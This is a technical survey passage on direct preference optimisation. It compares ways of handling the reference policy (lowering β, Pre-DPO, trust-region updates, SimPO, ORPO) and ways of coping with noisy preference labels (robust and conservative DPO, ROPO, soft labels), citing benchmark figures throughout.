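HyPO and constrained preference optimisation adjust the reference margin pair by pair. Developers can also change the reference policy's role across the whole dataset by lowering β to weaken the penalty, using a different model as the reference policy, updating it during training, or leaving it out of the loss. Each option has beaten standard DPO in some experiments, but many of these gains shrink when DPO's own β is well tuned, and no option is best in every setting.

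### Weakening the penalty

Liu and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback at five values of β, starting from the two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models used to make Zephyr and Tulu 2. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for both models. For the Mistral-based Zephyr model, it also shows how often the implicit reward and the policy rank held-out pairs correctly.

| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Implicit reward correct (Mistral) | Policy correct (Mistral) |
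|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The best β was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, compared with the usual 0.1. At 0.01, Tulu scored lower than it had without any DPO, and at 0.005 its output became incoherent.

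At β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranks 71.8% of pairs correctly and the policy only 49.5%. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly whenever training has raised the margin at all, while the policy does so only if the final margin is above zero. The gap is large because DPO rarely raises a negative reference margin above zero, a pattern Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 7B.

A smaller β narrows the gap because the loss depends on β times how far the margin moves. To reduce the loss on a pair from 0.69 to 0.5, the margin must rise by about 4 at β = 0.1 and by about 43 at β = 0.01. Only the rise of 43 is comparable to the spread of reference margins that Yang and colleagues measured, so only that rise reverses many rankings.

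Better ranking did not guarantee better answers. Mistral's policy ranked most accurately at β = 0.005, where its score had already dropped by almost 4 points. Chen and colleagues saw the same mismatch between ranking and answer quality late in Pythia's training. They saw it again when they multiplied the reference margin in the loss by factors from 0 to 2, in the models that moved far from their starting weights. They speculate that pushing the margins too hard damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

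Liu and colleagues found that as β fell, a small set of tokens changed drastically in probability. Some average log-probabilities fell by around 10, equivalent to a 22,000-fold drop in probability. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token was suppressed most, which helps to explain why models trained with a small β write longer answers. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it can stay moderate while a few tokens change enormously.

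The best β also varies between models. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched seven values from 0.005 to 1 for four other starting models. The best value was 0.005 for the two models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and 0.01 and 0.05 for the two instruction-tuned releases. Since 0.005 was the lowest value tried, a weaker penalty might have suited the first two better, although the same value had ruined Tulu. Lowering β needs no new code or extra model, but it needs a sweep for each starting model.

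### Replacing the reference policy with a better model

If the reference policy is a poor anchor, a stronger model might be a better one. The pair weights then change from the first step, because the trained model and the reference policy no longer start out equal. A pair's initial weight is

σ(β × (reference margin − starting margin)).

With β = 1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.99 if the stronger model's margin is 5 higher than the starting model's, and 0.007 if it is 5 lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the starting model has the smaller margin. This resembles distillation, but only of margins and only on the pairs in the dataset.

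Liu and colleagues tried two replacements for the reference policy: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best result over all values of β.

| Starting model | Itself as reference policy | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

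The strongest replacement reference policy did not produce the largest gain. Mistral gained 4 points with a reference from its own family and lost a little with the far stronger Llama 3. Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, gained slightly with Llama 3 and did worse with Mistral Instruct than with no preference training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference policy must resemble the trained model, perhaps in architecture or pre-training data. This conclusion rests on four combinations of models, and Tulu 2's gain with Llama 3 was only 0.7 points. Those two models do not even share a tokeniser, so it is unclear which kind of resemblance matters.

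With a suitable replacement, the best β rose to 1, which makes sense if a better reference policy justifies a stronger penalty for moving away from it. After training, however, Mistral scored just below the model used as its reference policy, so a developer who already has that model could use it instead.

Pre-DPO avoids the need for an outside model. It works in three steps:

1. Train the starting model on the preference pairs, with DPO or with SimPO, a loss without a reference policy that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced in *SimPO*.
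2. Make the result the reference policy.
3. Go back to the original starting model and train it with DPO on the same pairs.

In the third step, a pair starts with a weight above one half if its margin rose in the first run, and below one half if its margin fell. At β = 0.05, a rise of 20 gives a weight of 0.73 and a fall of 20 gives 0.27. The method therefore favours pairs that the model learned easily, like FocalPO but unlike HyPO. A mislabelled pair that conflicts with the rest of the data should lose weight, but one that the model learned well in the first run will gain weight.

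The closed form suggests that, at the optimum, Pre-DPO amounts to DPO with a weaker penalty. In the example with a 20% chance of the good answer, A, and many labels, one round at β = 1 raises that chance to 40%. A second round at β = 1, with the 40% policy as the reference policy, has its optimum at 65%, the same as a single round at β = 0.5 starting from 20%. Any further benefit must come from the order in which the model learns the pairs in real training.

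Pan, Shen and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate for every method. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores. Models marked "fine-tuned" had received only supervised fine-tuning.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 10.5 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 35.0 |
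| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 24.8 | 34.7 | 27.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 54.6 |

The second run added 2.5 points on average and improved the Arena-Hard score in seven of eight cases. It also doubles the training time, so it should be compared with two passes of ordinary DPO. On the two Llama models, Pre-DPO scored 12.5 and 39.3, while two passes of DPO scored 11.0 and 35.2, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

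There is weaker evidence that the first run provides useful advance information about particular pairs. When the researchers split UltraFeedback in half and trained a smaller Qwen model, using a reference policy that had seen the same half raised the score from 11.6 to 13.9 for one half, but only from 13.9 to 14.1 for the other.

### Updating it during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference policy follow the trained model. Their method, trust-region DPO, has two versions. The hard update copies the trained model into the reference policy after a fixed number of steps. The soft update mixes the two models' parameters after every step:

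new reference parameters = w × trained parameters + (1 − w) × old reference parameters.

The argument for updating the reference policy is that the weights in DPO's gradient approach zero as the margins grow, which flattens the loss surface. If the probabilities of both responses in a pair are falling at that point, further training can do little to reverse the fall, and the lost probability goes to text outside the dataset. An update resets every implicit reward to zero and every weight to one half. For example, a pair whose margin has moved from −47 to −10 at β = 0.1 has a weight of 0.02 before a hard update and 0.5 after it. In a small simulated task, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, and both versions of the update reduced this.

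Updating the reference policy removes the fixed anchor. If each stage between hard updates reached its optimum, A's probability in the A/B example at β = 1 would rise from 20% to 40%, 65% and 83%, and further updates would push B's towards zero. The soft update can loosen the penalty even faster. With w = 0.8, the value used for Llama, a steadily moving model stays only about a quarter of a step ahead of its reference policy. All weights then remain close to one half, and the learning rate and length of training become the main limits on how far the model moves from the original.

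On Llama-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning, the reported AlpacaEval score rose from 18.2 with DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard ones. For the instruction-tuned Llama, it rose from 40.3 to 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with hard ones. These gains are probably too large, because Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the DPO scores from the SimPO paper instead of running DPO themselves. Their fine-tuned Llama already scored higher before preference training, at 8.5 compared with 6.2 for the one in the SimPO paper. For the instruction-tuned model, the training data also differed, with each pair drawn from eight sampled answers instead of five.

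Their experiments with Pythia models used DPO baselines from the same setup. GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each trust-region model with DPO's, on dialogue and on summarisation, at three model sizes. Hard updates won more comparisons than they lost in five of the six cases, but soft updates did so in only three. At 6.9 billion parameters, soft updates lost on both tasks.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested whether updating the reference policy, as trust-region DPO does, achieves anything that lowering β would not. Using Pythia 2.8B, they varied β for both DPO and trust-region DPO and plotted GPT-4's quality ratings against the KL divergence from the original model. The two methods scored equally well at small divergences, but at large ones DPO's quality declined while trust-region DPO's did not. This is the best evidence that how a policy moves away from the original model matters as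 well as how far it moves, though it comes from one small model and 150 prompts.

Updating adds a schedule to tune, and the best settings did not transfer between models. Pythia did better as the interval between hard updates grew from 64 steps to 512, but the Llama runs used 32. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as a ready-made option in TRL, a common training library, and combines the two update rules by mixing parameters at fixed intervals. It justifies updating on the grounds that a KL penalty eventually dominates the loss. DPO has no separate penalty term, so the falling weights are the more accurate explanation.

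### Dropping it from the loss

The simplest way to drop the reference policy is to delete its margin from DPO's loss and change nothing else. Liu and colleagues did this with Mistral and retuned β. The resulting policy scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. Again, the policy wrote worse answers despite ranking more pairs correctly (69.7%, compared with 60.5% for DPO).

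They also prove that this loss corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Deleting π_ref is therefore the same as replacing an imperfect reference policy with one that gives every possible text equal probability, however well or badly written. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) overstates the result in concluding that the KL constraint is necessary, because the model still improved on its original 7.57 and other restraints can take the constraint's place.

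SimPO's main restraint is to divide each log-probability by the response's length:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β × (average log-probability per token of y_w − the same average for y_l) − target).

Here β only scales the difference between the responses' average log-probabilities and does not penalise departure from a reference policy. Dividing by length helps when, for example, the chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 and the rejected one has 200 tokens with an average of −0.6. The totals are −150 and −120, so a loss on totals treats the chosen response as 30 behind and pushes the model to inflate the probabilities of long responses. On averages, the chosen response is already ahead by 0.1. The target adds pressure to widen that lead. With β = 2 and a target of 1, the pair's weight stays above one half until the lead reaches 0.5 per token.

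Meng and colleagues tested length normalisation and the target by removing each in turn on two Mistral 7B models. Without length normalisation, the models' AlpacaEval scores fell from 21.5 to 11.9 and from 32.1 to 19.1, and their output became long and repetitive. Without the target, the scores fell to 16.8 and 30.9. Raising the target kept improving the ranking of held-out pairs, but beyond a certain point the answers got worse.

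Neither part keeps the model near its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models to do so. They measured a reasonably small KL divergence from the starting model, but acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. SimPO still starts from the fine-tuned model, so a poor one can do harm even though it no longer appears in the loss.

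Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, use supervised fine-tuning as the restraint and merge it with preference training in a single stage. Let p(y) be the response's probability per token, the exponential of its average log-probability, and let odds(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y)). Then

ORPO loss = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)).

The first, supervised term imitates the chosen response, and the second, weighted by λ, separates it from the rejected one. In the larger ORPO models, λ is usually between 0.1 and 0.25. *RainbowPO* (2024) also identifies the supervised term as ORPO's regulariser. Contrastive preference optimisation, the translation method, has a similar term. Because ORPO is anchored to the chosen text instead of a reference policy, it depends more directly than DPO on the chosen responses being worth imitating.

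Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with DPO on small OPT models, using a reward model as the judge. On Anthropic's dialogue data, ORPO won 41.7% of comparisons at 125 million parameters and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. Its answers to the same prompt were more alike than DPO's. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO also outscored Zephyr on AlpacaEval 2, by 12.2 to 11.0. However, Zephyr was trained with DPO at β = 0.1, and DPO reached 16.25 at β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues cite a later ORPO score of 14.7, which is still lower.

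Dropping the reference policy saves a modest amount of memory and time. ORPO needs two forward passes per pair where DPO needs four. According to the survey, DPO's reference policy doubles the memory requirement, but Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used only about 10% less memory than DPO and took about 20% less time. The reference policy is frozen, so it needs none of the gradients and optimiser state that take up much of the memory in training. DPO can match SimPO's memory use if it computes the reference probabilities separately.

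### Comparisons with equal tuning

In the original 2024 experiments, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval in all four setups. Later comparisons are less uniform. In the Pre-DPO experiments, SimPO led by 2.6 and 9.9 points on the two models with only supervised fine-tuning, while DPO led by 2.5 and 0.5 on the instruction-tuned ones. Pan, Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction-tuned models trained on pairs of their own answers, which differed less in length, so SimPO's length normalisation had less to correct. DPO's best β was at the edge of the search range in both cases where SimPO led and in neither of the others, so a wider search might have reduced SimPO's lead.

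Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses, including DPO, SimPO, ORPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed rise in the margin. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, these four were within 1.4 points of each other. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO scored 21.5, ORPO 20.9, IPO 19.1 and DPO 19.0, with overlapping confidence intervals. With Mistral 7B, SimPO was best on Arena-Hard and IPO on AlpacaEval. The more consistent difference was between losses that compare the two responses with each other and losses that score each one separately, and the comparing losses did better on the 7B and 8B models.

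ORPO performed about as well as DPO only after a substantial change. In its original single-stage form, it scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval with Llama 3.1 8B. Moving supervised fine-tuning into a separate first stage and deleting its term from the loss raised the score to 24.1, close to DPO's 23.4. Starting from the fine-tuned model but keeping the term gave only 13.4, so the term, which was meant to replace the reference policy, was apparently lowering the score.

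One result may favour keeping the reference policy. When the starting model had seen only 1% to 5% of the supervised data, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference policy, did better than the other losses. This is surprising, because a barely trained model should make a poor reference. But the reference policy may not be the cause, because at 3% of the data, three other losses that use one did worse than a similar loss without one.

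Neither of these tuned comparisons includes trust-region DPO, and Liu and colleagues did not test their outside replacements against SimPO. Sweeping β is the natural first step for a developer choosing between the options. It is the easiest change, and without it, a gain from any of the others may only show that the original penalty was too strong.

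## How much damage do random labelling errors do?

Tuning β or changing the reference policy helps only if the labels are mostly correct, and raters make mistakes. The simplest kind of mistake is a random flip, where each label is reversed with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, regardless of what the two responses contain. Random flips weaken the preferences a model learns but don't reverse them as long as ε is below one half. In experiments, performance falls only slightly until about 30% of labels are wrong, then falls quickly. Loss functions designed for noisy labels help mainly when the noise is heavy, and label smoothing, the best known of them, can make performance worse.

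### What flips do to the learned reward

Suppose that a share p of raters truly prefers A to B. A label in favour of A appears either when a rater prefers A and the label survives, or when a rater prefers B and the label flips. The observed rate is therefore

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO's optimum reproduces the observed preference rate instead of the true rate, p. If p is above one half, the observed rate is too, so the better response keeps the higher reward. But the learned reward difference, which is the logarithm of the observed odds, shrinks.

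In the A/B example, 73% of raters prefer A. With ε = 0.2, only 64% of labels rank A higher, and the learned reward difference falls from 1 to 0.57. At β = 0.5, this lowers A's probability under the optimal policy from 65% to 44%. B becomes the more likely response because the reference policy gives it a higher probability than A, and the smaller reward difference no longer offsets that.

| Flip rate | Learned reward difference | A's probability, β = 0.5 | A's probability, β = 0.1 |
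|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 65% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 54% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 0.57 | 44% | 98.7% |
| 30% | 0.37 | 35% | 91% |
| 40% | 0.19 | 27% | 61% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |

For a single pair, then, noise has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, and lowering β from 0.5 to about 0.28 would bring A back to 65%. No single change to β can correct for the noise across a whole dataset, because flips shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones. At ε = 0.2, very small differences keep about 60% of their size, while a difference of 3 falls to 1.22, about 41% of its size. Even a unanimous preference can't produce a learned difference above log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

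All of this assumes many labels per pair. If each pair has only one label, flipping 20% of the labels raises the share of A/B pairs whose label favours B from 27% to 36%, and training pushes the margin on each of those pairs the wrong way without limit. Real training probably lies between these two cases, because correct labels on similar pairs can offset errors, at least until the network starts to memorise individual labels.

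### Experiments with known error rates

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of label noise, meaning the share of labels that disagree with some better source, such as an expert. Most of the estimates lie between 20% and 40%. Estimates for human raters on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, range from 19% to 37%. Those for reward models range from 21% to 37%, and those for AI raters from 15% to about 41%.

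Measuring the damage requires data whose correct labels are known. The experiments started from T5 models with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned either to summarise Reddit posts or to hold a dialogue. Each model generated eight responses to every prompt, which made four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the correct labels. After DPO, it was also used to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

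Gao and colleagues then corrupted the labels in three ways:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise draws each label with probability σ(reward difference/γ), so most errors fall on pairs of similar quality. Raising γ produces more errors.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's reward before comparing the two, much as an inaccurate reward model would.

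At a given error rate, the type of noise made no significant difference. Below 30% noise, adding another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Others repeat the larger figure without mentioning that it applies only at high noise levels. Liang and colleagues, for instance, write that 10% more noise may lower DPO's win rate by 30%.

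The closed form gives a curve of much the same shape. Suppose half of a model's answers are good before training, raters always prefer a good answer to a bad one, and β is 0.5, as in these experiments. With many labels per pair, the optimum gives good answers 99% of the time at 10% noise, 94% at 20%, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. Each 10-point rise in noise lowers the share of good answers by more than the last. The first errors do little harm because the labels favour good answers far more strongly than needed for the model to give them nearly every time.

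Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels are pure chance, the trained model lost to the starting model more often than it won. The formula predicts no change at 50%. A likely reason for the mismatch is that each pair had only one label, so the model could fit meaningless labels and drift away from its starting point.

The stochastic labels also cast doubt on how many of the reported errors are mistakes. With γ = 1, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and interpolating between the settings that Gao and colleagues list gives "noise" of about 21% on the summaries and 29% on the dialogues. Raters who behaved as DPO assumes and made no mistakes would therefore produce disagreement well inside the published range. A remedy that corrects for 25% flips will overcorrect if most of the flipped labels record honest differences of opinion about close pairs.

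### Stronger regularisation and filtering

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from unreliable labels by limiting how much the model changes during training. Raising β generally did not help, and it hurt in some of the summarisation runs. Raising dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, did significant harm.

Raising β doesn't help, as the A/B example would suggest. With 20% flips, doubling β from 0.5 to 1 lowers A's probability from 44% to 31%. Flips have already reduced the labels' influence relative to the reference policy, and a higher β reduces it further.

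Filtering out low-confidence pairs worked better. Gao and colleagues computed a confidence for each pair by applying the logistic function to the gap between its two gold rewards, then dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, so the confidence evidently depended on the size of the gap and not on whether the label agreed with it. With stochastic and Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved results at every noise rate on both tasks, although it discarded more than half of the pairs. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made results worse.

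Filtering did not help against random noise. Random flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones, so removing the close pairs leaves the error rate unchanged.

The benefit is also somewhat idealised, because the filter used the gold reward model. A developer with that model could correct the labels instead of filtering the pairs. In practice, the confidence estimates would have to come from a weaker model, which may be least reliable on the pairs that most need checking.

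### How much noise can a model tolerate?

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse theoretically how labelling errors affect DPO and several related losses. They consider random flips at rate ε and "uncertain" labels, which are drawn in the same way as Gao and colleagues' stochastic noise. They define risk as the share of new pairs on which the trained model's implicit reward ranks the wrong response higher.

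The theorem says that the risk stays close to zero as long as

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N),

where N is the number of training examples and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. In this formula γ measures how tightly the examples cluster (it is unrelated to the γ above). With enough well-clustered data, then, a model can tolerate error rates approaching one half. The price is the amount of data. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors, so going from 20% to 40% noise multiplies it by nine.

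These guarantees assume a simple task. Each prompt belongs to one of two groups, and each group has a different single token as its correct response. The prompts' embeddings, which are the network's internal vectors for them, form two clusters on a sphere. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere, and the cluster centres point in sufficiently different directions. The guarantees also assume that training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

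Im and Li checked these assumptions on Llama-3.1-8B. The embeddings' lengths varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to their own cluster's centre was 0.96. Neither figure is strong support for the assumptions. The model's normalisation layer makes the lengths nearly equal by design, and a high similarity to the centre shows that the vectors point in a common direction, but not that the clusters have the assumed shape or lie far apart.

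The tests on real data are more persuasive. Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements that either fit or oppose a behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The centres of the two clusters of statements were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that cannot communicate), but only 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy on the well-separated behaviour withstood more label noise, while accuracy on the other began to fall almost linearly at a low noise rate. The pattern held for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops widening the gap in implicit reward once it is large enough.

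Separation depends on the model as well as the data. For the safety behaviour, it was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned 8B model, which was also more robust to flipped labels. Im and Li suggest that developers measure separation before training and choose a noise-aware loss if it is low.

It is unclear how far this carries over to open-ended writing. Sorting statements into two groups is much easier than telling two long answers apart. The tests also measure only ranking, which can improve while a model's answers get worse, as happened with Pythia.

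### Correcting the loss for flips

If the flip rate is known, a developer can build it into the loss. Let z be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), which is DPO's loss. Reversing the label turns ℓ(z) into ℓ(−z). Two corrections mix these terms with opposite signs:

conservative DPO loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z)

robust DPO loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

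Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a form of label smoothing that treats every label as probably right but possibly wrong. Smoothing leaves the loss biased, so *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced an unbiased version, whose average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels. If the loss is ℓ(z) on the clean label and ℓ(−z) on the flipped one, and labels flip with probability ε, the average weight on ℓ(z) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is 1, and the weights on ℓ(−z) cancel.

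With many labels per pair, the two losses move the optimum in opposite directions. The table shows the A/B example at β = 0.5 when the real flip rate is 20%. With clean labels, A would get 65%.

| Loss | Flip rate assumed | A's probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 44% |
| Conservative DPO | 20% | 33% |
| Robust DPO | 10% | 51% |
| Robust DPO | 20% | 65% |
| Robust DPO | 30% | 88% |
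| Robust DPO | 40% | 100% |

Conservative DPO smooths the labels, which acts like a second round of random flips. The labels favour A 64% of the time, but the model is trained as if they did so only 58% of the time. Robust DPO recovers the clean preference exactly, but only if the assumed flip rate, ε, is correct. Overestimating ε exaggerates the preference for A, and in this example the loss has no finite minimum if ε is set above 36%.

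With one label per pair, conservative DPO looks much better. Its loss is lowest at a margin of z = log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2, so the margin stays finite, whereas DPO's would grow without limit. Robust DPO's loss has no lower bound, whether the pair's label is right or wrong. As z grows, DPO's weight on a pair falls to zero, but robust DPO's never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or one third at ε = 0.2. A model flexible enough to memorise its data could therefore fit wrong labels harder under robust DPO than under plain DPO.

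Removing the bias also adds variance. Flips give DPO's loss on a pair a variance of ε(1 − ε)z². Conservative DPO multiplies this by (1 − 2ε)² and robust DPO divides by it, so at 40% noise the conservative loss has one twenty-fifth of DPO's variance and the robust loss has 25 times as much. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance is bounded if the division by 1 − 2ε is left out, which doesn't change the optimum. But leaving it out shrinks the useful signal too. The cost reappears in their main theorem, where the gap in reward between the trained and optimal policies is at most of order

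[1/(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n)

for n pairs and a policy with d parameters. Keeping that bound fixed at 40% noise takes 25 times as many pairs as with clean labels, the same scaling that Im and Li found by a different route. The theorem covers log-linear policies, in which only something like a network's last layer is trained, and it needs the fine-tuned model's responses to cover the relevant features well.

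Chowdhury and colleagues found robust DPO less sensitive to added noise than DPO or conservative DPO in their own experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data. Their theory assumes the noise rate ε is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Estimating it from the data is a separate problem.

### Giving up on labels the model disputes

Liang and colleagues designed ROPO to work without knowing ε. DPO gives its largest weights to pairs where the implicit reward contradicts the label, which is sensible if the model is wrong and harmful if the label is. ROPO adds a second term to the loss:

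ROPO loss = [4α/(1 + α)²] · [ℓ(z) + α σ(−z)].

The new term, σ(−z), cannot exceed 1, which limits the damage that one badly mislabelled pair can do. With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, a pair whose label contradicts the implicit reward by 3 has a weight of 0.39, compared with 0.95 under DPO. HyPO does the opposite and gives extra weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

With many labels, random flips don't change the optimum of the new term, because it depends only on which response the majority prefers and not on the size of the majority. A 51% preference and a unanimous one therefore both push the margin to infinity. Liang and colleagues keep some of DPO's loss partly to soften this effect.

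After a round of training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. On Reddit summaries, deliberately flipped pairs made up 60% of the highest-loss 20% under ROPO's loss and about 34% under DPO's. For each dropped pair, ROPO samples three new answers to the prompt from the model and may add one to the data as a rejected response, with one of the original responses as the chosen one. No one compares the two, so this step assumes, as SPIN does, that the original response is better.

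Liang and colleagues tested all of these losses in 2024 on two 7-billion-parameter models, flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with those of an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback, and with the dataset's chosen summaries for TL;DR, the Reddit data. Each cell gives the win rates at the three noise levels.

| Method | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Mistral, TL;DR | Llama 2, TL;DR |
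|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 | 56.8 / 42.4 / 35.2 |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3 / 63.6 / 58.9 | 59.4 / 56.6 / 49.4 | 52.2 / 47.4 / 43.0 |
| Robust DPO | 87.0 / 84.5 / 83.2 | 62.4 / 54.4 / 52.6 | 54.8 / 49.0 / 46.0 |
| ROPO | 91.1 / 88.6 / 87.7 | 79.0 / 77.8 / 75.8 | 78.8 / 78.0 / 79.2 |

Robust DPO was worse than DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset with no added noise, better in three at 20% noise, and better in all six at 40%, by between 0.5 and 10.8 points. This is roughly what we would expect from a correction with high variance. Conservative DPO beat DPO in only three of the six cases even at 40%. Its scores should be treated with some caution because the paper's formula for it swaps the two weights, and code that followed the formula would train the model towards the rejected response.

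ROPO did best throughout, but the added noise cannot be the only reason, because ROPO led DPO by 16 and 22 points on the summaries even with no labels flipped. Liang and colleagues infer that the original data contain many errors. However, ROPO also trains for more passes and adds fresh samples from the model, and either could help on clean data.

Tests that added the parts one at a time, with Mistral on UltraFeedback, show more clearly which ones protect against flipped labels. At 40% noise, changing the loss raised the score from 82.7 to 86.3, adding filtering raised it to 88.1, and adding new samples lowered it slightly to 87.7. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in these tests changing the loss raised the score about twice as much.

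Their results also suggest that stopping DPO after one pass avoids some of the damage without extra computation. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate on the summaries fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three, while ROPO's rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. The model seems to learn the pattern shared by most labels early in training, then fit the mistakes in later passes.

### Recording how sure the raters are

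Much of the damage from labelling errors comes from reducing every comparison to a single winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) studies data in which each pair of responses is labelled with an estimate, s, of the share of raters who would prefer the first.

Conservative DPO can use such data by putting s in place of 1 − ε. This is no longer a correction for errors. If s is accurate, the loss has the same optimum as DPO with many labels per pair, which is also RLHF's. Geometric averaging instead uses

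−log σ((2s − 1)z),

so a tie has no effect and a near-tie has little. The two losses give a pair the same weight at the start of training, s − 1/2. They separate later. For a pair with s = 0.55 whose z has reached 2, conservative DPO has a weight of −0.33 and pulls the margin back. The geometric version has a weight of 0.05 and keeps pushing gently in the same direction.

The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The larger PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels and judged the results. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat PaLM 2-L's. DPO used the same labels, rounded to a winner and a loser.

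| Method | TL;DR | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | Everyday plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 16.9 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Geometric averaging | 19.3 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 |

Geometric averaging beat DPO by two to three points on every task. Conservative DPO did worst on the plans, where many labels were only moderately confident. When the researchers removed the most confident labels from that dataset, conservative DPO's score fell further, to 68.6, while DPO reached 84.8 and geometric averaging 86.9.

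Yet conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the rater would prefer. DPO predicted 94.0% of preferences correctly on pairs like those in its training data, but only 61.6% when one of the plans came from GPT-4.

The paper attributes this mismatch between predicting and writing to greedy decoding, in which a model always produces its most probable token. For instance, in the A/B example, the correct optimum at β = 1 gives A 40% and B 60%, so a system that always outputs the more probable answer will always answer B. Conservative DPO trains the model towards this optimum, while DPO and geometric averaging overshoot it and may make A the more probable answer. If greedy decoding is the explanation, a lower β should also help conservative DPO, because it moves the optimum towards A.

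The same AI rater, PaLM 2-L, produced all the soft labels and graded the final models, so a preference peculiar to it would count as quality in both the labels and the grades. Votes from several people per pair would be a better test.

### When the errors are not random

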